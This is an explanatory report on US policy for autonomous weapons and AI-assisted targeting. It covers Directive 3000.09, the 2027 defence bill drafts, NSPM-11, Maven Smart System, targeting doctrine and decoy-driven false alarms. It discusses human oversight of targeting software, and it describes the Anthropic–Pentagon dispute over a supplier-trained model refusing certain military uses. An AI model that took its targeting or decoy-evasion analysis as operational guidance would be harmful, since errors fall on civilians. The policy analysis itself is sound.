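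The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Any one of the officials involved in the reviews may request a waiver. It covers only the senior review, so the testing rules, the legal review and the law of war still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The law now requires notice to Congress, so legislators should at least learn of any waiver.

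### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the review and the working group, but no major new limits on developing weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw more clarification than substantial change. The update was partly routine, since the Department of Defense is required to reissue directives at intervals, according to its *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

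Some of the wording changed. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator", while the 2023 text has only "operator". This change looks editorial, because the new text defines an operator as a person. A more practical change extended the exemption for supervised defences, which in 2012 covered crewed platforms and installations, to the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels.

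### The legal review

The military services must also have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to buy or modify, including those exempt from the senior review. The lawyers check whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. If a weapon needs the senior review, they complete a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. The United States conducts these legal reviews under its own policy rather than under Additional Protocol I.

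In a weapon review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether attackers can direct it at a military target in the way they intend to use it. The last question is difficult for a missile that searches for its target, because the answer depends on test data. If the seeker recognises launchers nine times in ten, the lawyers still need to know what it attacks the tenth time. The missile may pass if it hits an empty field, but if it hits a delivery lorry, they would probably have to limit its use to places without lorries.

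Such a review covers normal, expected use, so it cannot make any particular strike lawful. The commander must still assess conditions on the day, such as buses on the road. Software also changes more often than the weapons these reviews were designed for. The directive requires a review when a weapon undergoes "modification", but does not specify how much model retraining counts as a modification.

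### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore doesn't normally cover a program that analyses satellite images, ranks forty launchers and proposes a missile for each, because the program fires nothing. The same software would be covered if it were built into a missile battery, since the directive lists pointing out targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. A separate program serving a whole headquarters is much harder to bring under the directive, although it may influence thousands of strikes.

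This gap is serious because the directive requires testing, legal review and perhaps the approval of three senior officials for a seeker that could mistake fuel trucks for launchers, but none of these for recommendation software that could make the same mistake. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and the law of war still apply to the software. It may also go through ordinary acquisition testing, particularly now that the Maven Smart System, which the deputy secretary made a formal programme of record in March 2026, has a permanent place in the budget. But neither these rules nor ordinary testing guarantees realistic trials against an enemy who is trying to fool the software.

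*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes redefining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. The paper argues that the existing definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, and that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software directing many drones. CSIS wants the United States to field that software faster and considers indefinite caution itself a risk while Russia learns from combat.

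The proposal would close less of the gap than it seems to. CSIS expects the new definition to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but the definition requires the ability to engage targets without a person. Most targeting AI in use lacks that ability because it must wait for an officer's approval. Lawyers might, however, read "capable" to include software that could send orders straight to the launchers if a setting didn't prevent it.

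A Just Security article argues for smaller changes. It says the Pentagon should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible for the result if they did. Missile launchers make this problem worse because their crews drive off soon after firing. The article also says the Pentagon should state where "agentic" software belongs, meaning AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. That would help only if the Pentagon's answer brought such software under some form of review.

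These suggestions address different faults, and the Pentagon could adopt both. The scattered formation is more urgent for weapons already in service. For recommendation software, though, a proposal from the House of Representatives is more direct than either.

### The 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The language, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think-tank, called it a "big change". He thinks a conventional planning staff has built-in checks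 because it brings together many people with different expertise, whereas nobody can easily see how an AI reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects it to be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

The phrase "materially influence" is broad enough to cover a weather forecast. But the quoted text calls for guidelines, not for three under secretaries to sign off on each program, so the Pentagon could match the checks to each program's risk. It should run realistic tests with decoys on tools that propose targets, but probably need not do so for tools that schedule tankers.

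According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's bill would write the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and make the phrase more specific. Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would record failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

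Some of this would be hard to apply to a missile in jammed airspace, where nobody can supervise it or take manual control. Either the rules would bar such a missile, or the Pentagon would have to argue that a built-in cut-off is a sufficient means of termination. The records and the repository look more useful, because investigators cannot reconstruct an error that the software did not log. Testing is the weak point, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

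Negotiators from both chambers agreed on a joint text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December 2026. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the section headings for procurement and research cover standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI. None mentions Directive 3000.09, human judgement or targeting software. Such provisions could appear in later parts of the bill, so the headings do not show whether the House or Senate language survived, and the committee drafts are not enough to cite either version as law.

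### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

The White House had meanwhile ordered its own revision of Directive 3000.09. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum gives few instructions about the content of the update. It should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct.

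A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that if an American weapon killed civilians in a country hosting American bases, that country's government might withdraw access or overflight rights, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such deaths. He asked Hegseth six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendation software as well as by weapons.

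NSPM-11 does not order the Pentagon to cut tests, so Gallego was objecting to the risk that it would. That risk is real, because someone has to decide which barriers are "unnecessary", and a 90-day deadline makes it easier to delete steps than to design better ones.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No published rewrite can be found as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version available to the public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, in which case the law would still require it to notify the defence committees and explain the changes.

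### Whether a supplier may set limits

NSPM-11 also addresses whether a company that supplies an AI model may restrict how the military uses it, a question the directive does not cover. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over such restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials denied any interest in either excluded use, but held that a contractor should not dictate operational decisions to the armed forces.

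After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company sued. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both orders were interim, and later rulings may have replaced them.

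NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the termination rule as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle.

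The ban on disabling systems is easy to defend when it means a remote off switch, since no commander wants a supplier to shut down the targeting software during a raid. But a supplier that discovered its latest update confused fuel trucks with launchers would also have to persuade the government to let it withdraw the update. Contractual limits, by contrast, leave the system working and rely only on the customer's promise. A model trained to refuse certain requests falls somewhere in between, and a strict reader could say that it "prevents use".

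Anthropic's argument about reliability supports testing, and the Pentagon's argument about who decides supports making that testing a public responsibility. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, but it cannot see classified operations, and its restrictions no longer apply once the buyer switches to a competitor. For weapons, the senior review is a better place to settle the matter because the reviewers can examine the whole system. Recommendation software has no equivalent review, so a supplier's terms may be one of the few written limits on its use.

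### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would own

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), it is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. The command does not exist yet. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version.

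Its approved mission is to work with industry and the joint force to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The planners want it to have the power to buy equipment and powers that normally belong to a military service, and intend to discuss these with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds if Congress does not act. The Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command was broader in some respects, covering training, doctrine and the use of the systems in operations.

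The command's published mission does not give it the senior review, which would stay with the under secretaries and the vice chairman unless a rewritten directive moved it. The command would more likely submit weapons for approval, as the services and Special Operations Command do now. However, the Senate bill would make the head of its proposed command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. The officer responsible for fielding drones quickly would then also run the trials to determine whether they are ready, and the Pentagon's shrinking test office would be the main independent check on the results.

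## Who may select a target and who may order the strike

Nobody may use a weapon without an order, even after it has passed every test. In American forces, the power to give that order passes from the president and the defense secretary to the commander of a joint force, who can delegate parts of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out who does what in the 2018 edition of their targeting manual, JP 3-60, the latest public edition.

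### From nomination to order

Suppose an enemy command post directs the missile launcher from two floors of an office block, across the street from a clinic. An analyst who suspects this nominates the building for target development, in which staff work out what a possible target does and why attacking it would help. The analyst also starts an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the building under a unique number.

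The folder is the main record of why staff believed the building was a target. A separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Target Development Standards*, prescribes its structure and includes a sample checklist. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the instruction also has rules for citing sources, so that a reader can see the evidence that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store. The instruction warns that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" (quoted in Aftergood 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). Citations matter more when software drafts the folder, because a fluent summary reads the same whether or not it has a source.

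Once the folder meets the required standard, the command post goes on a list of candidate targets, which the intelligence staff manage. The commander may then ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it, meaning to check that the analysts have understood what the building is for. The 2018 manual makes vetting optional and recommends it for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else or that may also have a civilian use. Vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' answer doesn't bind the commander, and its purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". If an agency replied that the soldiers seemed to have moved out, the commander would still make the decision, but one who ignored that reply would struggle to show that the staff had done everything feasible to verify the target.

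The next step is validation, in which a validation board or similar body checks whether attacking the post would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for the result, but can delegate approval to a targeting board, usually chaired by the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander.

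A validated target goes on the joint target list if it has no special restrictions, or on the restricted target list if forces may attack it only in certain ways, for example without cluster munitions. The manual's example of a restricted target is a set of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses but friendly forces also need. Anyone who wants to exceed a restriction must get approval from the headquarters that imposed it.

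The clinic belongs on the no-strike list, which the intelligence staff keep. It records places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the war. If the enemy moved the command post into a listed school, staff would have to request the school's removal from the list before anyone could authorise a strike on it. Software that checks targets only against the list would not flag an unlisted clinic, even though the law protects it just as much as a listed one.

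Trained and certified staff then estimate the civilian harm from each weapon planners are considering. The manual doesn't allow anyone to authorise a strike, or refer it upwards, "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That should rule out software that approves every strike below a set number of expected deaths. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the region, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

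A military lawyer reviews the choice of target and the forces assigned to it. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The manual calls for a lawyer to be immediately available at every level of command.

The components then nominate targets from the two lists for a set period, often a day, and the air component normally combines the nominations into one list in order of priority. The draft may contain more targets than the force can attack, so staff draw a line where they expect resources to run out. The joint force commander, or someone with delegated power, approves, rejects or changes the list. Particular units then receive tasking orders to strike.

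By this point, an investigator could reconstruct most of the human decisions from the command post's folder, lists, harm estimate and orders. The investigator could also reconstruct the software's contribution if the folder showed which entries the software had written.

### Permission, identification and authority

Rules of engagement are orders that define when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. The president, the defense secretary and operational commanders use them to add policy to the law of war, so the rules may forbid an otherwise lawful strike. American forces have standing rules for operations abroad, and commanders can request or grant extra powers for a particular mission.

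Positive identification means establishing what a target is from its observed characteristics. The manual lists several methods, including visual recognition, analysis of electronic signals and systems that distinguish friend from foe. Its definition doesn't require a person to make the identification. Any requirement that a person confirm a classifier's finding would therefore have to come from the rules of engagement or from the identification criteria that the commander issues at the start of the cycle.

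Engagement authority is the power to order the strike. A drone crew may be certain that a truck is the launcher they are looking for and still have to wait, perhaps because the rules forbid attacks near a border or because only the air component commander may give the order. A high confidence score from software helps the crew identify the truck, but it gives them no more authority to strike it.

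### When a target appears suddenly

A launcher, unlike an office block, may be gone by tomorrow, so the joint force commander can designate time-sensitive targets in advance. These targets are so dangerous or valuable that the force will divert aircraft and sensors from other work to attack them. The manual lists mobile long-range surface-to-air missiles among the systems a commander might select for immediate response. Only the joint force commander may make this designation, because it involves accepting a higher risk in advance.

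Subordinates can then act without asking again. The manual recommends giving authority to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. The authority might go to a duty officer in the air operations centre, who applies the commander's priorities and stated tolerance for risk. The officer's staff must still make the same kinds of checks as for the office block, but faster. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) explains how to do this in more detail, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders can't see how the checks work under time pressure.

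A strike that could cause a diplomatic crisis or heavy civilian harm may need approval from Washington, even when time is short. The manual acknowledges that a target can be both politically sensitive and time-sensitive, and gives the example of a ballistic missile site where the expected civilian harm exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. Preparation can save time, but it won't give officials in Washington current information about who is near the missile.

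Political risk is a good reason to keep authority at a senior level, because a captain cannot be expected to know how a strike near a neutral border would affect an alliance. A senior headquarters also has more lawyers and analysts to assess the risk to civilians, and may know that intelligence officers want to follow the launcher to its depot before anyone destroys it. The need for speed and the risk of jamming favour delegation, because a distant general depends on a radio link to see the launcher and a local commander may have fresher information. The manual allows the level of authority to vary with the war. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

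Delegation works best when the senior commander can describe in advance when they would approve a strike. For the launcher, that is fairly easy in an empty valley and very hard in a town. A sensible order might let the duty officer approve strikes in the valley but require them to refer any strike in the town to the senior commander. It should also say what happens if the link between them fails. For instance, the duty officer could still approve strikes in the valley, but nobody could attack in the town. Without such a rule, the duty officer has to guess whether they may approve a strike when they get no reply.

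AI can strengthen the case for delegation by speeding up target processing. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of an account by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target doesn't mean striking it, but 5,000 a day is one about every 17 seconds. No commander could consider each of them, so a force that tried to attack at that rate would have to delegate widely or approve targets in batches.

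Faster staff work also makes it easier to keep strike authority with senior commanders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to produce options that quickly. If a complete target folder could reach a general in seconds instead of hours, the general could use the time saved to decide, but commanders may choose not to use it that way. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the story was about "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

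A smaller staff can also leave one officer performing several of the steps from nomination to order, even if the procedure still lists them separately. Using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A headquarters of 20 therefore has to decide which steps different people must perform. Eli Talbert proposes that the analyst who finds a target should never be the commander who authorises the attack, which seems a minimum and takes little time.

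### The 2026 revision of JP 3-60

The Pentagon approved a revised JP 3-60 in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June. The Pentagon had not released the new text by September, so the public knows its wording only through press accounts. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the central phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision reportedly presents these as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems.

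Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from initiating strikes to monitoring them. The quoted words don't support this, because they contrast a possible future with present practice. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of Western reporting, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), says that humans initiate the action under current rules, a qualification Wondrasek's post omits. Sputnik is a weak source on the Pentagon, but it has little reason to invent a detail that makes the Pentagon look more cautious. It also reports that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson, quoted in the same article, attributed the revision to several years of study and lessons from a variety of situations.

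The 2018 edition contains nothing comparable about AI initiating action. It describes targeting automation as "decision support technology" and encourages commanders to automate steps where possible, but most of its examples are databases, weapon calculations and the electronic transfer of approved lists. It advises against automating work that depends on fast-changing information. In its example, software passes on weather data that no forecaster has reviewed, which could lead someone to approve a risky strike based on an out-of-date report. The revision reportedly aims to use AI to "increase the tempo of operations", but information goes out of date soonest in fast-moving operations. The revision does keep some of the earlier caution, warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

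A lot depends on what "initiates actions" covers. If software redirects a satellite towards a suspicious truck while an analyst watches, few people would object. If it sends a missile at the truck while an officer watches, it has taken over the decision that the process from nomination to order was designed to give to a commander. Craig Albert, whose War on the Rocks commentary Wondrasek summarises, describes monitoring as people supervising AI-generated recommendations and watching for changes, such as civilians gathering around a target. This is closer to current practice than the quoted phrase suggests, because someone must still accept each recommendation. Albert also worries that people under time pressure will approve recommendations mechanically, and wants Congress to define meaningful human control in law and make funding depend on compliance.

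Even on the broader reading, the revision doesn't authorise AI to start strikes. Joint doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, but it doesn't replace the Pentagon's rules on weapons. Directive 3000.09 would still require the senior review, unless an exemption or waiver applied, if software and a missile together chose and attacked a target while an officer only watched. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, in a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That is a commander's public assurance, not a rule, so a successor could drop it without amending any policy.

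The revision would still matter if it led staffs to plan for monitoring. An investigator can find a commander's strike order and ask why the commander gave it, but there may be no order to find if software starts the strike and an officer doesn't object. Responsibility would then have to rest with whoever activated the system and set its limits, and the doctrine would need to name that person. The Pentagon should publish at least its definition of "initiates", because the term could mean either moving a camera or firing a missile, which is too vague for training.

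### What AI may do at each step

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a study on the National Defense University's website, proposes giving AI more latitude in combining and classifying intelligence while requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. Current public rules come close to this, with exceptions for some weapons. Employment principles like those Deveraux (2026) proposes in *A Human-Centric Framework* should separately set how senior an officer must be to release a weapon that searches for its own targets.

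The table is an interpretation of the 2018 manual and Directive 3000.09. "Decide" means that software settles the matter without a person, and "act" means that it carries out a step. A "no" under "decide" means the rules give the decision to a person, even where they don't expressly ban software from making it. Secret rules for a particular operation may be stricter.

| Decision | May AI propose? | May AI decide? | May AI act? | On what authority |
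|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set priorities and limits | Yes | No | No | Joint force commander, under orders from the president and defense secretary |
| Build a target folder | Yes | Routine filing only | Yes, by retrieving and entering data | Intelligence staff and components |
| Validate a target and list it | Yes | No | Yes, by distributing the approved list | Joint force commander or a delegated board |
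| Remove a place from the no-strike list | Yes, by flagging a change of use | No | Only to record a person's decision | Intelligence staff keep the list; a commander must request removal before a strike |
| Judge whether civilian harm is acceptable | It may calculate the estimate | No | No | Commander; the defense secretary or president above set criteria |
| Identify a target positively | Yes | Unclear, since the definition names no person | Yes, by directing sensors | Commander's identification criteria and the rules of engagement |
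| Order a strike on a particular target | Yes | No | Yes, by transmitting the order | Commander with engagement authority, or a delegate |
| Choose a target after launch | Yes | Only in an autonomous weapon that has approval, an exemption or a waiver | Yes, within the limits set at launch | Commander who orders the launch, under Directive 3000.09 |
| Stop an attack | Yes | Yes, if designers built in that function | Yes | Commander or operator; Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or seek input if it cannot stay within its limits |

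## Finding and checking targets with AI

Somebody has to notice a launcher among everything else the sensors record before staff can open a folder on it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) traces intelligence agencies' interest in using machines for this work to the Cold War, when American photo interpreters tried early computer methods on their backlog of satellite film.

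The Pentagon's main tool for this work is Maven Smart System, map-based software built largely by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its staff protested. The software had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026.

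### How Maven works, stage by stage

CSIS drew its account from official video demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the reporter Katrina Manson. These sources vary in strength. The demonstrations show what a user can do in a prepared scenario, while many of the figures come from Manson's interviews. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds first-hand observation. Its research team interviewed members of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and watched a development exercise in June 2023, but the paper deliberately leaves out operational details.

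Maven first takes in data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown. The sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Analysts used to collect these from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

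Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. The models are trained on thousands of labelled pictures, and they score how well each object fits its label. Analysts can confirm or reject the label.

Next, the software has to combine sightings. If a satellite photographs a truck at ten o'clock and a drone films one nearby at ten past, they may be the same truck. Such programs generally compare position, time, speed and type. If the program wrongly matches a fuel truck with an earlier sighting of a launcher, it can label the fuel truck as a launcher. If it wrongly counts one launcher as two, the staff see an extra launcher. CSIS reports that Maven fuses its sources on a single map, but it does not describe the rules Maven uses to match them. An investigator would need those rules to explain a mistaken strike.

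A user can then nominate a detection as a target, and the software passes the request up the chain of command. Once the target is approved, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or launchers by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. In official demonstrations, a user compares the options, chooses one and orders the strike on the same screen. In the Army's version, once a person approves, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own command system, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Sensors then record the result, and Maven can store the damage assessment.

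The steps from yellow box to strike order are well documented, but there is little documentation of how often the boxes are right. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Outsiders may find it harder to get such figures in future. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office, which took over Maven in 2026, has since changed its name and redesigned its website, and that experts have urged it to publish as much as it used to.

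### The CSET case studies

Both Probasco papers come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the source of the often-repeated comparison between 20 soldiers using Maven and 2,000 people in 2003. The corps' first experiment with the software, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", but by 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting. The corps improved the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise in which soldiers found practice targets and, in the later stages, fired live rounds at them.

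The 2,000 people supported the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. Many consider that cell the most efficient of its kind in American history. Probasco found that the corps matched its efficiency in exercises, but this does not show whether 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000 did. Some of the reduction in staff probably has little to do with AI, since Maven also gave Army units direct access to satellite data and replaced manual requests with digital ones.

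Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing else and each decision needed only one person, that person would have 72 seconds to make it. That may be long enough to reject an obvious farm vehicle, but it is not long enough to find out whether a launcher in a town is a decoy.

The 2026 paper describes proposed software for two other processes. One is the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's air missions and takes 72 hours. Staff spend about 24 of those hours developing and ranking targets, 30 choosing weapons and aircraft, and six writing the orders, with some overlap between the stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could assign aircraft to targets in minutes, much as delivery companies schedule their vans, so that this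 step would take a few hours with human review instead of 12 to 18. They think choosing the weapon for each target still needs experienced people.

Their best argument for the change is safety. Headquarters keep target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides, which become inconsistent. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from last night's copy, aircraft may bomb the building. A single shared database would prevent that error, though any wrong entry in it would reach everyone at once.

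The second proposal would extend Maven to the resupply of artillery ammunition. Maven already holds the planned targets, but the Army's reports on its own stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. In a similar example from the air study, software finds two suitable jets and two free pilots for a strike but cannot tell whether the pilots are qualified to fire the missile. For both processes, the authors consider access to such data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Until staff have that access, Maven's top-ranked weapon may be one that nobody can fire. This mistake would mostly waste time, so it is less serious than a mistake about the target, which can kill the wrong people.

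### Why most alarms can be false

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose sensors record 10,000 objects in a region, 40 of them missile launchers. The detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It therefore finds 36 launchers but also flags about 100 of the 9,960 other objects. Only 36 of its about 136 alarms are right, or about 26 per cent.

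In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *L* the number of launchers and *N* the number of other objects, the share of alarms that are correct is *dL* / (*dL* + *fN*). When *N* is far larger than *L*, even a tiny *f* can produce more false alarms than true ones. A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate, because it labels almost 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.6 per cent accurate.

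If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it passes about 32 of the 36 launchers and only one of the 100 false detections. About 97 per cent of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the two checks together miss almost eight of the 40 launchers.

The improvement depends on the second check making errors independently of the first. Suppose that 30 of the 100 false detections are decoys, and that the second check accepts a decoy as readily as a real launcher. It would then pass 27 of the 30, leaving many more false detections than if the errors were independent.

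| Checks in the invented example | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 36 | About 100 | About 26% |
| Second check with independent errors | About 32 | About 1 | About 97% |
| Second check that 30 decoys also fool | About 32 | About 28 | About 54% |
| Second check that repeats every answer of the first | 36 | About 100 | About 26% |

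Shared data can produce the case in the last row even without decoys. Two models trained on the same pictures tend to make the same errors, and an analyst who looks at the same blurred image may make the same mistake as the software. A useful second check needs a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted radio signal to compare with a photograph, though a well-equipped enemy may build a decoy that transmits.

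Searching a smaller area also helps. If other intelligence shows that all 40 launchers are in a district with only 400 objects, the same detector flags 36 launchers and about four other objects, so about 90 per cent of its alarms are right. The share of wrong alarms in one search is therefore a poor guide to the share in the next unless the tester also reports how rare the targets were.

### The West Point design

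Someone must check these alarms, and there may be thousands. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to decide which alarms need a person's attention at each step. They worked at the Army War College. Their paper, hosted by West Point, is undated but cites web pages they consulted in January 2022.

For every detection, their controller uses nine rules to combine the AI's confidence score with the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a volume knob. People must do the most checking when confidence and tolerance are both low, and the least when both are high.

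The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in a score does not suddenly remove a check. In the paper's example, confidence is 66 out of 100, halfway between moderate and high, and risk tolerance is 33, halfway between low and moderate. Four rules apply with equal weight. Each gives a value of 0 for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum, and the controller averages these values. An average below 0.25 means minimum checking and one above 0.75 means maximum. If the controller's nine rules are symmetrical, the average in this example is 0.5, which means moderate checking.

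With maximum checking, a person verifies the software's output at every step. With moderate checking, a person reviews the output only if the confidence score or the estimated danger to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold. With minimum checking, software does everything up to the last step. At all three levels, a human makes the final decision to fire.

A system that sorts detections by how much checking they need is better than one that gives each the same few seconds, because analysts' attention is scarce. If every detection waits in one queue, a real launcher may drive away while analysts examine tractors that the system mistook for launchers. Lowrance and colleagues also give the case of troops about to be overrun, whose commander would reasonably accept a higher risk of error.

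The weakness of this design is that it relies on the classifier's confidence score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and a good decoy is built to cause that error. The controller would then send detections of the most convincing decoys down the path with the fewest checks, and the officer at the end might be the first person to look at them. Separately, officers in that position may not question what the software shows them.

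The setting also combines different kinds of risk. Commanders may accept danger to their own troops, or the chance of missing a launcher, but the law still requires them to make every feasible check to protect civilians. The paper suggests adding the likelihood of civilian harm as a further input, and any version used in practice would need it. Such a version should also count how many independent sources support a detection, because that count is a better guide than the score to whether the target is a decoy.

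The authors present the controller as a concept for others to experiment with. They recommend that analysts regularly examine raw images without AI prompts, because nobody can otherwise discover the targets the AI misses. Units could also send analysts a random sample of high-scoring detections to measure how often these trusted detections are wrong. The authors also suggest later replacing the rules with a system that learns from human corrections. This is less appealing, because if tired analysts stopped correcting errors, the system would learn to reduce checking.

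### Language models that rank targets

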